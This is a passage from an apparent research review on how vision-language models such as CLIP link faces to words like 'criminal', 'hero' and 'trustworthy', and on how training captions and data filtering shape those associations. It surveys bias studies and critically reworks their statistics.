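All three models chose both words more often for men. The widest gap was for the word of praise, "genius", which CLIP chose over "man" and "woman" for 35.6% of the men and 0.6% of the women. This fits the caption counts, in which crime words and most character words appear more often with men. Testing only the negative words would have made CLIP look simply biased against men.

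The racial figures are harder to interpret. In CLIP, the groups that get "criminal" most often also get "hero" most often, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.99 across all seven groups. This suggests that other labels easily outscore "White" and "Black", perhaps because captions so often use those two words to describe objects. A bias against a group should instead produce more "criminal" labels and fewer "hero" labels. More specific labels did not help much, since CLIP still chose "criminal" for 34.9% of Black men and "hero" for 39.4% when the list included labels such as "Black man".

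Comparing the two words within one group avoids this problem, since both are then compared against the same other labels. BridgeTower chose "hero" twice as often as "criminal" for White faces, but chose "criminal" slightly more often for Black faces. This contrast does not hold across models, since ALIGN favoured "hero" for every group and CLIP favoured "criminal" for nearly every group. The results for occupations are more sensible. CLIP labelled 6.4% of firefighters as heroes and none as criminals. Among ten occupations, it chose "criminal" most often for judges (6.0%), who work in settings where captions mention crime.

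Some of the study's interpretations are doubtful. Sun and colleagues treat a neutral word as a sign of hidden bias, so they count it against CLIP that it chose "person" for 44.5% of women and 32.3% of men. But "person" is a correct label for a woman. The fourth model, OWLv2, is an object detector that the researchers adapted for the test. It chose "liar" over "man" and "woman" for every celebrity, which probably reflects a poor fit between the model and the task more than a bias against celebrities.

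### Correcting the score

Sun and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining, which multiplies each label's score by a separate number. A program starts all the numbers at 1 and adjusts them, using 20 labelled pictures from each class, to give the correct labels higher probabilities. "Criminal" is never a correct label, so weakening it can help raise those probabilities.

In the example with scores of 21 for "criminal" and 20 for "person", a multiplier of 0.9 would lower the "criminal" score to 18.9, and "person" would win with a probability of 75%. The correction improved average accuracy across classes in 99% of the 240 tests with a single attribute. When "person" was added to CLIP's list of labels for celebrity faces, the correction raised this accuracy by almost 38 percentage points.

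The correction changes only the choice of label, not the embeddings. Because the program multiplies every face's score for "criminal" by the same number, someone who searched a photo library for that word would still get the same faces in the same order. The association also remains for any other system that uses the embeddings. The correction works only for words the developer has thought of, so a multiplier for "criminal" does not correct the use of "crook". Since the researchers measured success by accuracy, the results do not show whether the remaining errors fall evenly on different groups.

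### Letting each word choose its faces

Rival labels disappear if the question runs the other way. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compiled 374 words in categories such as crime, behaviour and occupation, partly from earlier tests and partly from suggestions by GPT-3.5. They call the list So-B-IT. For each word, they retrieved the 100 FairFace pictures closest to it and counted who was in them. They also calculated an association score for each word *c* and group *G*:

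$$\text{score}(c,G)=\frac{\text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to faces in } G-\text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to other faces}}{\text{standard deviation over all faces}}$$

The subtraction keeps a word from scoring higher just because it lies close to faces of every kind. A score of 0 means that the group is no closer to the word than everyone else is.

In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION's 2 billion English pairs, the highest-scoring crime word was "terrorist" for Middle Eastern faces (1.05), "felon" for Black faces (0.37), "psychopath" for White faces (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino faces (0.20). If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random Middle Eastern face has about a 77% chance of being closer to "terrorist" than a random other face. For Black faces and "felon", the chance is about 60%, where 50% would mean no association.

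Middle Eastern people also had by far the largest excess of crime words in LAION-400M's captions, so this measure agrees with the captions better than the 2021 forced-choice results do. But the comparison is loose because the 2021 model was trained on different data.

In lists of top words, the scores matter more than the words, because some word must come first for every group, however weak the link. The highest-scoring political word for Black faces was "populist", with a score of -0.07, which means that every political word on the list was closer to other faces on average. Among crime words, the best match for women was "abnormal", with a score of 0.02.

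Hamidieh and colleagues also tested a CLIP model that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. It had the lowest gender bias of the four models in the study but the highest racial bias, and it linked Middle Eastern men to "terrorist" more strongly than the original CLIP did. They conclude that removing one bias can worsen another. But one of the two models used 16-pixel squares and the other used 32-pixel squares, and the results on the Chicago faces show how much that difference alone can matter.

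### Near-synonyms and rewording

Two words with similar meanings can get very different results. Sun and colleagues found that CLIP chose "fraudster" for 66.7% of male celebrities and "thief" for 1.5%. Among the neutral words, it chose "person" for 32.3% of them and "citizen" for 0.6%. A likely reason for the gap between "fraudster" and "thief" is that news stories about fraud often carry a plain portrait, while "thief" also appears with film posters, game characters and book covers. A word that usually accompanies portraits may then score well on any portrait, even if CLIP has not learned to associate famous men with fraud.

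The competing labels affect which one a model chooses, even when one label is correct. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP a set of surveillance pictures with at least six captions for each, and it chose the correct caption 91.8% of the time. When they added a nearly correct caption, such as one with the wrong colour of car, accuracy fell to 51.1%.

In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared faces with a list of labels that had few words for people. The list contained the roughly 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, plus "people" and "face". They counted a result as harmful if most of the five closest labels were names of primates, "pig" or "cockroach". With only two general words for people, even a model that ranked both of them first could fail this test. The rates of harmful results were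 therefore high, although the rates for the same kind of label had been almost zero on the Chicago faces.

One CLIP model failed for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2, a newer model, failed for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. But every model failed more often on people with darker skin, with averages of 72.9% for the darkest tone and 21.6% for the lightest. Larger CLIP models were consistently worse when Hazirbas and colleagues weighted each failure by the model's confidence, but not when they only counted failures.

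Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, asked five assistants about 100 character traits in five ways, such as "Is the person in the image brave?" and "Does the person look brave?". The probability of a "Yes" changed significantly with the wording. That alone doesn't show that the gap between groups changed, because a wording can make "Yes" more likely for everyone. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested the gaps with two rewordings on each of three tasks and found them mostly stable, with a few large exceptions. At least one of its questions was about a visible trait, wavy hair, so the result may not apply to bravery.

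Malik and colleagues report bias scores of 98 to 100 for all five models, where 100 means a significant difference between groups for every trait. High scores are easy to reach because a trait counts as biased if any one of the five wordings shows a difference significant at the 5% level. A model with no bias would score about 23 if the five tests were independent. With 5,010 pictures, even very small differences can be significant. Even so, LLaVA showed no significant difference by skin tone for two of the 100 traits, "brave" and "heroic".

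### Faces that give no grounds for an answer

A person asked to sort the Chicago portraits into criminals and others could refuse, or answer that a face doesn't show such a thing, but CLIP has to pick one of the labels it is given. Radford and colleagues write that any developer can define a class "and the model will provide some result". Adding the label "cannot tell" would not help much, because CLIP would score it like any other caption, by how well it matches the picture. Web publishers rarely write "cannot tell" under a portrait, so the label's score would not measure doubt. Having the system give no answer when every label scores below a minimum similarity would be closer to a refusal. But "criminal" may match a portrait well enough to pass that minimum, because police photographs are portraits too.

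Because clothing and expression are held constant in the Chicago pictures, the model has little to go on besides the face. In a preliminary check, Birhane and colleagues found that the label "criminal" correlated highly with the width of the face relative to its height and with prominent cheekbones. They compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features. Nothing in these pictures shows whether anyone broke a law, so a forced choice can show that a model has attached the word to certain faces but not whether it would use the word correctly when a picture does contain evidence. To test that, an auditor could photograph the same people in the same clothes while they break into a car or pull someone from a river, and see whether the label depends on the act or the face.

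## Probes that compare models with human first impressions: trustworthy

People agree to some degree on who looks trustworthy, even though a face is poor evidence of whether someone can be trusted. Researchers can use this agreement to test a model on the word without making it choose between labels. They collect many people's ratings of a set of faces and check whether the model puts the faces in a similar order. A close match means that the model has learned a shared impression rather than a fact about the people shown.

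### What people see in a face

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) summarises research on how people judge character from faces. People need only a very brief look at a face to judge character, and a longer look mainly makes them more confident. Even the youngest children tested do this. These judgments affect votes, criminal sentences and careers, although they have little or no basis in reality.

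Some researchers think first impressions of trustworthiness contain a little truth. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men who saw pairs of women did better than chance at picking the one who had reported no infidelity. When men rated the women one at a time, their ratings had no accuracy. In one experiment, men chose correctly more often when the two women differed more in how trustworthy they looked, but that experiment used fewer than 20 pairs.

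Agreement between people is also limited. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how a person would judge faces in new trials. Predictions from the group as a whole correlated with the person's judgments at 0.295, and predictions from a model fitted to that person correlated at 0.338. An average rating captures much of what people share, but it doesn't exactly match any one person's judgments.

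Features other than a smile could also make a face look trustworthy. In *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that people rate faces with more distinctive shapes as less trustworthy, but that how masculine or feminine the shape is made no significant difference. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) cites work finding that impressions of trustworthiness tend to depend on the mouth and chin, which could reflect the effect of a smile or of the jaw's shape.

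### 43 models and 1,004 faces

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024), Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues compared 43 CLIP models with human ratings of 1,004 faces made by an image generator. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 traits by moving a slider between two ends, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". The traits ranged from age and hair colour to "smug" and "electable".

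For each face *x*, the researchers calculated the difference between two cosine similarities:

$$m(x)=\cos(x,t_{+})-\cos(x,t_{-})$$

Here *t*₊ is the embedding of "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and *t*₋ that of "a photo of someone who is devious". The second prompt uses "devious" instead of "not trustworthy" because CLIP handles negation badly. Captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, so CLIP may match "a photo with no apples" to a photo of apples. The models and the people were therefore given slightly different questions, since an untrustworthy person may be unreliable without being devious.

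The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the model's scores and the average human ratings. The correlation is 1 if both rank the 1,004 faces in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Because only the order matters, a model could score every face as closer to "devious" and still have a correlation of 1.

To study the effect of training data, they used 27 models that other researchers had trained on 80 million, 400 million or about 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. Each dataset size had nine models, covering three designs and three lengths of training. The table shows the mean correlation for some of the traits.

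| Trait | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Electable | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | -0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that the model and the average rater agree on which of two faces looks more trustworthy about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation of 0.88 for "happy" corresponds to about 85% agreement. Correlations varied widely among the nine models trained on the most data, with a standard deviation of 0.18 and a maximum of 0.59. The best model trained on 400 million pairs reached 0.35, about the same as the average for models trained on 2 billion.

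Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of traits that cannot be seen, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest dataset. "Trustworthy" fits this conclusion well, since its correlation with human impressions rose by 0.42 from the smallest dataset to the largest, more than for any other trait and well above the average rise of 0.11. Other traits that cannot be seen fit less well. The correlation for "smart" had already peaked at 400 million pairs, the one for "gay" was 0.30 even with the smallest dataset, and the one for "liberal" fell as the data grew.

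The rarity of the word may be a better explanation. Across all traits, neither the number of training examples a model went through, counting repeats, nor the model's size had a detectable effect. Some models trained on 80 million pairs went through each pair about 400 times, while some trained on 2 billion went through each pair little more than once. New captions seem to have helped where repeating old ones didn't. If, say, one caption in a million contained "trustworthy", the smallest dataset would have 80 examples of the word and the largest about 2,300. Wolfe and colleagues did not count how often the word appeared in the captions.

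### Traits on which people agree

The models matched human ratings best on the traits people agree about most. Across the 34 traits, the correlation between human agreement and the models' match with human ratings was 0.73 for OpenAI's models, 0.76 for models with extra training on faces, and 0.72 for the LAION models. Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to caption writers' use of visual shortcuts, such as taking a certain look as a sign of honesty. The more people share a shortcut, the more consistently it appears in the data.

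There are two simpler reasons to expect the same correlation. First, people agree on age and happiness because these are visible in the picture, and visible things are easier for a model to learn whether or not anyone is prejudiced. Second, when people disagree, their average ratings are noisier, which limits how well any model can match them. If a second group of raters' averages correlated with the first group's at only 0.64, even a model that had learned the true averages would correlate with the first group's at only about 0.8.

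The models did worse on "Black", "White" and skin colour than human agreement would predict, which is better evidence that captions matter. With 2 billion pairs, the correlation was 0.41 for "Black" and 0.00 for "White", although skin colour is easier to see in a face than intelligence. Web captions often use both colour words for objects, so it seems to matter whether captions apply a word to faces, as well as whether people can agree on it.

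*AlignFace* (2026) provides indirect support. It tested how well different systems match people's judgments of how similar two faces are. Encoders trained on images with captions did relatively well, while several trained on images alone were among the worst. But judging how similar faces are is different from judging trustworthiness, and the encoders may differ in more than their use of captions.

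Wolfe and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to collect captions that contain "trustworthy" and check whether people rate the faces beside them as more trustworthy than other faces.

### Portraits of trustworthy people

Image generators that use CLIP to process prompts could reproduce the impressions it has learned. Wolfe and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion. For each trait, they had each version make 25 portraits from a positive prompt, such as "a realistic portrait photo of someone who is trustworthy", and 25 from the opposite prompt.

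They scored the portraits with an image model trained on object categories rather than captions. They fitted a direction in its embeddings to the human ratings of the 1,004 faces, so that faces people found more trustworthy lay further along it. A portrait counted as trustworthy-looking if its score was above zero. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of trustworthy-looking portraits that the classifier identified with the share of its positive predictions that were correct.

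In SDXL-Turbo, "attractive" had an F1 score of 0.98 and "trustworthy" had 0.12, the lowest of the 34 traits. With 25 portraits from each prompt, a score of 0.12 means the classifier recognised only two or three of the "trustworthy" ones. The other two generators scored 0.51 and 0.64 for "trustworthy". A classifier that called all 50 portraits trustworthy would score 0.67, so none of the three results is evidence that the generators draw trustworthy people the way humans imagine them.

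The 0.12 also doesn't prove that the word has no effect on SDXL-Turbo's images. A zero point that suits the original faces may be wrong for portraits in another style, and nearly all of them could then be classed as untrustworthy whatever the prompt. The researchers checked their method on "outdoors", where it scored 0.94, but a background is far easier to recognise than an impression of character.

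They also used the classifier to compare SDXL-Turbo's portraits of White and Black people. It rated the portraits of White people as more dominant, attractive, electable and happy. The difference in trustworthiness was not significant, but the classifier performed so poorly on this trait that it could easily have missed a real difference.

### Is it just a smile?

A model could match people's ratings of trustworthiness without having learned much about the word. When Wolfe and colleagues examined which traits go together in one CLIP model, they found "trustworthy" grouped with "smart" and "happy", whereas in the human ratings it was grouped with "cute". The model may therefore be giving smiling faces a higher score.

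That alone could produce a correlation of 0.36. Suppose people's ratings of happiness and trustworthiness have a correlation of 0.4. A program that reused its "happy" score, which matches human ratings of happiness at 0.88, would then match their ratings of trustworthiness at about 0.88 × 0.4, or 0.35, if its errors were unrelated to trust. (The 0.4 is invented.)

The models trained on 80 million pairs could already recognise happy faces, with a correlation of 0.76, but their scores for "trustworthy" were unrelated to people's. If the later models rely on smiles, they learned to associate the word with smiling from the additional data. They could have learned this from captions on advertisements with smiling salespeople, even if no caption writer had judged a face.

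The score might also reflect how pleasant a picture is in general. Psychologists call this valence, and CLIP predicts it well. Wolfe and colleagues used OpenAI's nine CLIP models to score 900 pictures of people, animals, objects and scenes on "something good" versus "something bad", and the scores correlated with people's pleasantness ratings at 0.67 to 0.78. "Trustworthy" and "devious" also differ in pleasantness. If the score reflects general pleasantness, that would explain why "smart" belongs to the same group, which a smile alone does not.

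### Changing one feature at a time

Smiles are hard to separate from other features in ordinary photographs. If young people smile more in pictures, for example, a model that favours smiles will seem to favour youth. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using computer-generated faces in which each feature changes separately.

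The set began with 100 faces. Each had six versions, one man and one woman for each of three racial appearances (Asian, Black and White), which were otherwise as alike as possible. Each version then had 29 variations in age, expression (from a frown to a broad smile), lighting or head angle. Including the unvaried versions, this gave 18,000 images. Human annotators had checked that the changes worked and that each person remained recognisable.

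The researchers tested one of OpenAI's CLIP models with groups of words from two psychological theories. "Trustworthy" is one of six words for warmth, along with "friendly" and "honest". It also belongs to a group called positive communion. The opposite group includes "untrustworthy", "dishonest" and "threatening". The researchers report averages for each group, so their results don't show how the model treats "trustworthy" on its own.

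They also subtracted each face's similarity to a neutral text such as "a photo of a person". The neutral text itself fit Asian women best and Black men worst, so without the subtraction, any word about people would seem to favour Asian women.

Expression changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Lighting and head angle raised or lowered the scores for favourable and unfavourable words together, which suggests that they affect how clearly the model can read a face rather than how favourably it rates the face. A smile raised the scores for favourable words. In the agency group, which has words such as "powerful" and "confident", it also lowered the scores for unfavourable words, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was -0.99.

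This supports part of the smile explanation, but the results for communion, the group closest to trust, are less consistent. The correlation was only -0.54 and not statistically significant. Smiling made men less similar to words like "untrustworthy", but it made Asian and Black women more similar to them. For White women, the similarity first fell and then rose. If the model simply treated smiles as trustworthy, the similarity would have fallen for all of them.

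The largest differences came from replacing one face with another of the same race, gender, age and expression, so something besides the smile must strongly affect the scores. Hausladen and colleagues did not collect human ratings of trustworthiness for these images, so it is unknown whether this is also what makes people trust a face.

Black women stood out most among the six groups. When they frowned, they had the lowest score in seven of the eight word groups, and their scores for warmth and competence rose most steeply as they smiled. Black women with the broadest smiles had the highest competence scores of any group. The seven word groups include the one with "untrustworthy" and "dishonest", so the model placed frowning Black women far from words for both good and bad character, rather than simply associating them with bad character.

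Age also had unusual effects. Black women had their lowest warmth scores in middle age, when White women had their highest. Competence scores fell with age for both groups of women, more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly level for men.

The researchers also measured overall differences between groups in standard deviations. Asian faces were closer to the words than Black faces were by 0.68, and closer than White faces were by 0.43. White faces were closer than Black faces by 0.31, and women's faces were closer than men's by only 0.11. The researchers calculated these figures without subtracting the similarity to the neutral text, so they partly reflect how well each group's faces match the word "person".

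The overall differences were similar in two collections of real photographs, but the age patterns for Black women did not appear. Hausladen and colleagues think differences in expression, lighting and pose hid them. The patterns could also be specific to the generated faces or to the single model they tested. Chen, Huang and colleagues later developed a method that could help decide between these explanations. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, they start from real photographs and edit only the facial features related to race and gender, leaving the clothes and background unchanged.

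### Newer encoders

*Understanding Human-Like Biases in VLMs via Subjective Face Analytics* (Roygaga and Bharati, 2026) concludes that the similarity scores of CLIP-like models align with human ratings of trustworthiness, but its detailed results are weaker for this trait. Roygaga and Bharati tested six encoders, including two OpenAI models and newer designs such as MERU and HyCoCLIP, with the text "a photo of a trustworthy face". On the faces that Wolfe and colleagues used, the encoders agreed with people about which of two faces looked more trustworthy in 33% to 58% of pairs. For "happy", the range was 68% to 76%.

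None of the six reached the 62% that corresponds to the average for Wolfe's models with the most data. This may be partly because the prompt has no opposite. Hausladen and colleagues found that CLIP places words such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" about as close together as two favourable words. A face that scores high for one will tend to score high for the other, and subtracting the score for an opposite such as "devious" removes some of what the two scores share.

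On the Chicago portraits, where everyone has a neutral expression, agreement on "trustworthy" was 42% to 51%. This is only weak evidence for the smile explanation. Agreement should be low when there are no smiles to detect, but the encoders did only slightly better on faces with varied expressions.

Roygaga and Bharati then had an assistant look at each face and write five captions about its trustworthiness. When they compared the faces with these captions instead of the fixed text, agreement on Wolfe's faces rose to between 72% and 79%. They take this as a sign that context improves the encoders' alignment with people. But the assistant had seen the faces, so its own impression of them may have raised the agreement.

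Assistants seem to have such impressions. *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports experiments by the psychologist Robin Kramer in which ChatGPT's ratings of trustworthiness tended to follow the human average. Ratings can be in a similar order to people's but still be higher or lower overall. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared assistants with 2,513 human raters on 102 photographs and found that the assistants consistently overrated attractiveness, which a rank correlation would not show.

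Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs of generated faces that differed in features people associate with trustworthiness, and asked which person was more trustworthy or more untrustworthy. Its answers matched the human impression 72.7% of the time, ranging from 97% for the pairs that differed most to 53%, no better than chance, for those that differed least. The 600 answers came from only 30 pairs, but the result held for related words such as "sincere" and "selfish". In 150 trials with pictures of rhesus macaques, GPT-4o picked the monkey that people had rated as nicer 66% of the time.

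Lehr and colleagues tested newer models only on competence. GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking face in 94% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89%, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. From earlier ratings, they estimate that people would choose that face in about 63% of trials. Part of the gap may arise because people disagree with one another, while a single model gives much the same answer each time.

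Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o most likely learned these impressions from ordinary writing that describes both people's faces and their character, but they did not test this. Shakespeare's Caesar, for instance, distrusts Cassius for his "lean and hungry look". If Lehr and colleagues are right, an assistant could keep these impressions even if its developers removed every judgment of character from the captions.

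## Comparing models trained on different data

If a model learns its associations from captions, a word used mostly in captions for pictures of women should be more strongly associated with women in the trained model, and models trained on different captions should learn different associations. Researchers can check both predictions because the OpenCLIP project publishes many models and names their training datasets.

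### From caption counts to model scores

Girrbach and colleagues did the first check, which was for gender. They started with a published list of 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,261 that appear in both a standard word database and at least 100 LAION-400M captions. For each word, they took the captions containing it whose images showed only men or only women, and calculated the share of those images that showed women.

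They then used the same kind of association score as Hamidieh and colleagues to measure how strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M associates the same word with women.

A straight line through these points predicts the model's lean fairly well. It accounts for 57% of the variation between words (R² = 0.57) with the computer-generated faces that Hausladen and colleagues used, 64% with a set of annotated photographs called Phase, and 71% with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The last figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, which means that, if both measures follow a bell curve, the word with the higher share of women in the captions also leans more towards women in the model for about 82% of word pairs.

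The researchers also used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate up to 100 usable pictures for each word, and counted the women in them. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, but counts from a different dataset still predicted the results, with an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Web captions from different collections therefore probably have similar gender leanings.

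The line misses some patterns. Words that captions use about equally for men and women tend to lean male in CLIP, and many words that captions use mostly for women still produced mostly pictures of men in Stable Diffusion. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03. Girrbach and colleagues think indirect links explain part of the remaining variation, since a word could pick up a gender lean from words that often appear beside it.

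The fit is weaker for evaluative words. R² was lower for So-B-IT, the word list by Hamidieh and colleagues, which contains more adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that adjectives often appear in captions unrelated to people, so the gender of whoever is pictured is a poor guide to how writers use the word. The line also fitted poorly for their crime words and personality traits. They attribute this to the small number of words, but the crime words may also fit poorly because their gender leanings vary little. All except "felony" lean male in both the captions and the model, so captions predict that a crime word will lean male but not which one will lean furthest.

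The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combine any given word with a picture of someone who isn't White. As a result, nobody has yet used this kind of comparison to link the large excess of crime words in captions for pictures of Middle Eastern people to a model's scores.

### The embedding association test

Comparing many models requires a score that doesn't depend on a list of rival labels. The embedding association test provides one. It is based on the implicit association test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories.

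The test uses four sets of words or pictures. *X* and *Y* are the things under study, such as flowers and insects, while *A* and *B* are pleasant and unpleasant items. For each flower or insect *w*, a program calculates how much closer it is to the pleasant items than to the unpleasant ones:

$$s(w)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

It then compares the two groups:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X\cup Y}$$

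Suppose flowers are on average 0.03 closer to the pleasant items, insects are 0.01 closer to the unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation is 0.025. Then *d* is 0.04/0.025, or 1.6. *d* cannot exceed 2 when the two sets are the same size. A negative value would mean that insects are more strongly associated with the pleasant items than flowers are.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models. They compared flowers with insects, musical instruments with weapons, women with men, European Americans with African Americans, and young people with old, expecting the first group in each pair to be closer to pleasantness. The pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures came from collections that people had rated. The pleasant words include "generous" and "friendliness",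 and the unpleasant ones include "murderer", "terrorist" and "deceit". Many other items, such as pictures of rainbow-like scenes and the word "cholera", aren't judgments of anyone's character.

The groups and the pleasant items could each be words or pictures. Only five of the 26 tests compare pictures of the groups with words, as a system does when it labels photographs.

On average, *d* was 1.34 for flowers over insects and 1.49 for instruments over weapons. It was much smaller for people: 0.36 for women over men, 0.25 for European over African Americans, and 0.01 for young over old. When the test compared photographs with words, the average for race was negative, meaning that photographs of African Americans were closer to the pleasant words. Models have also been found to choose "criminal" more often for Black faces. Both findings can be true because one group can be closer than another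 to a single unpleasant word and also closer, on average, to 25 pleasant ones.

### Which dataset a model learned from

Ghate and colleagues next fitted a regression that predicted *d* from a model's training dataset, the size of that dataset, the model's design and its number of parameters. The choice of dataset had a significant effect, but design and parameter count did not. Compared with models trained on CC12M, Google's collection of 12 million image-text pairs, models trained on LAION data scored 0.333 higher. Models trained on Data Filtering Networks (DFN) data, which another model had strictly filtered, scored 0.608 higher, the largest increase for any dataset. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to increase bias.

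The pooled score makes the gap between DFN and LAION hard to interpret. Eight of the 26 tests concern flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, where a high value means the model has learned what people find pleasant. If DFN data raised those eight scores by 0.4 and changed nothing else, the pooled score would rise by about 0.12, nearly half the gap. In six more tests, which concern gender, a model counts as biased if it associates pleasantness more with women than with men.

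Ghate and colleagues' comparison of these scores with performance on 35 standard tasks gives reason to expect such an effect. Models that did better on the tasks also tended to have higher scores for flowers over insects (an overall correlation of 0.56) and instruments over weapons (0.78). On gender, the correlation was -0.51 when the test compared pictures with words, so women tended to have less of an advantage over men in better models. Results for race and age were mostly not significant. Data that produce a more capable model could therefore raise the pooled score without making the model more biased against any group of people.

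The gap between DFN and LAION is also uncertain. Their 95% intervals overlap (0.380 to 0.835 for DFN and 0.125 to 0.541 for LAION). Both intervals are for differences from CC12M, and Ghate and colleagues don't report a direct test of DFN against LAION. DataComp, a filtered selection from a pool called CommonPool, scored slightly lower than the CommonPool family (0.360 against 0.399). This suggests that stricter filtering doesn't always strengthen associations, although some versions of CommonPool may have been partly filtered too.

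One possible explanation for CC12M's low score is that Google replaced people's names in its captions with a marker for "person". Ghate and colleagues suggest that this removed signals of social groups, but they didn't test the idea, which would require training the same model on CC12M with and without the names. The demographics of the people pictured probably don't explain the score, because Girrbach and colleagues found that CC12M's mix of genders and ethnic groups is similar to LAION-400M's, with somewhat more White people.

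Dataset size is another possible explanation. The dataset with the next-lowest score, YFCC15M, has only 15 million pairs, from the photo site Flickr, and models trained on so little data learn most things less well. The CC12M baseline may also be based on very few models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested nearly the whole OpenCLIP collection in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* and found fewer than three models trained on CC12M. An unusual baseline would shift every other dataset's score by the same amount, without changing their order.

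### How a trained model filters captions

A CLIP model serves as the filter that selects DFN data. Fang, Jose and colleagues built the filter in three steps (*Data Filtering Networks*, 2023).

1. They started with a small OpenAI model and trained it further on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had verified.
2. They tuned it on three standard collections, two of described photographs and one of labelled objects.
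3. They had it score all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool by cosine similarity and kept the top 15%, about 2 billion. A larger version, DFN-5B, drew on a pool of 42 billion.

A model's accuracy poorly predicted how well it filtered data. A filter with 30% lower accuracy on ImageNet than OpenAI's models could select equally good training data. The cleanliness of the filter's training data mattered more. When Fang and colleagues replaced even a small part of that data with unfiltered web pairs, the filter's selections became only slightly better than no filtering. The filter's selections thus depend on the 357 million verified captions it was trained on. These captions are not public, so outside auditors cannot count which words they apply to which people.

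*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes using a trained model to score image-text pairs as a particularly effective way to filter them, and notes that much of the mismatch between web images and texts is random. Removing random mismatches also strengthens prejudiced patterns, so such a filter could raise association scores even if it treated all groups alike.

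A filter can also add a tilt of its own, because its similarity scores contain whatever associations it has learned. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the filter keeps the top 15%. If it scores captions with a certain word 0.007 higher on one group's pictures, 18.5% of those captions will pass instead of 15%. The word then becomes 23% more common on that group's pictures, relative to other captions, than it was before filtering. If the filter kept the top 30%, the increase would be only 17%. (The numbers are invented, apart from the gap of 0.007, which is the one from the earlier example of a word twice as common as chance.)

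Repeated filtering could strengthen the bias. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that a model filtering its own training data tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned, which could favour majority views. Its proposed method mixes in other data to counter this.

### Whose pictures pass

*Who's in and who's out?* examines how such a filter affects pictures of people. The researchers took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, scored them with an OpenAI CLIP model and kept the highest-scoring 30%. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the pool, tested the same kind of filter as one of several simple methods.

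In a random sample of 100,000 images, about 11,000 contained exactly one detectable face. Among these, men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterward, because the filter kept a share of the men that was 3.8 percentage points higher than the share of women. The filter also kept older men more often than older women, but among people who looked younger than 20, it kept girls and young women more often than boys and young men.

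Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. When the researchers grouped faces by their similarity to the Chicago portraits, the filter kept Black faces at the highest rate and Asian faces at the lowest, so the results for race don't show a general exclusion of minorities.

In the comparison most relevant to evaluative words, captions with "queen" or "girl" passed the filter more often if they also mentioned women than if they mentioned men. Captions with "technology", "career" or "mature" passed more often if they mentioned men. A filter can therefore strengthen the link between a word and a gender even if every caption it keeps is accurate. The audit has no such figures for "hero", "criminal" or "trustworthy".

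Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 percentage points above the next. If "trustworthy" often appears with posed pictures of smiling professionals, the high pass rate would give those pictures more influence on what a model learns about the word. Well-known American and British news sites also had high pass rates, although news and media sites as a whole passed less often than average.

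These findings don't prove that bias in the filter caused the differences, since some groups' pictures may come from websites with more accurate alt-text. The researchers also didn't train models on the filtered data. DataComp's shared pool and fixed training budget would make it fairly simple to train the same model on selections made by different filters and compare its scores for the same words.

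### OpenAI's data and LAION's

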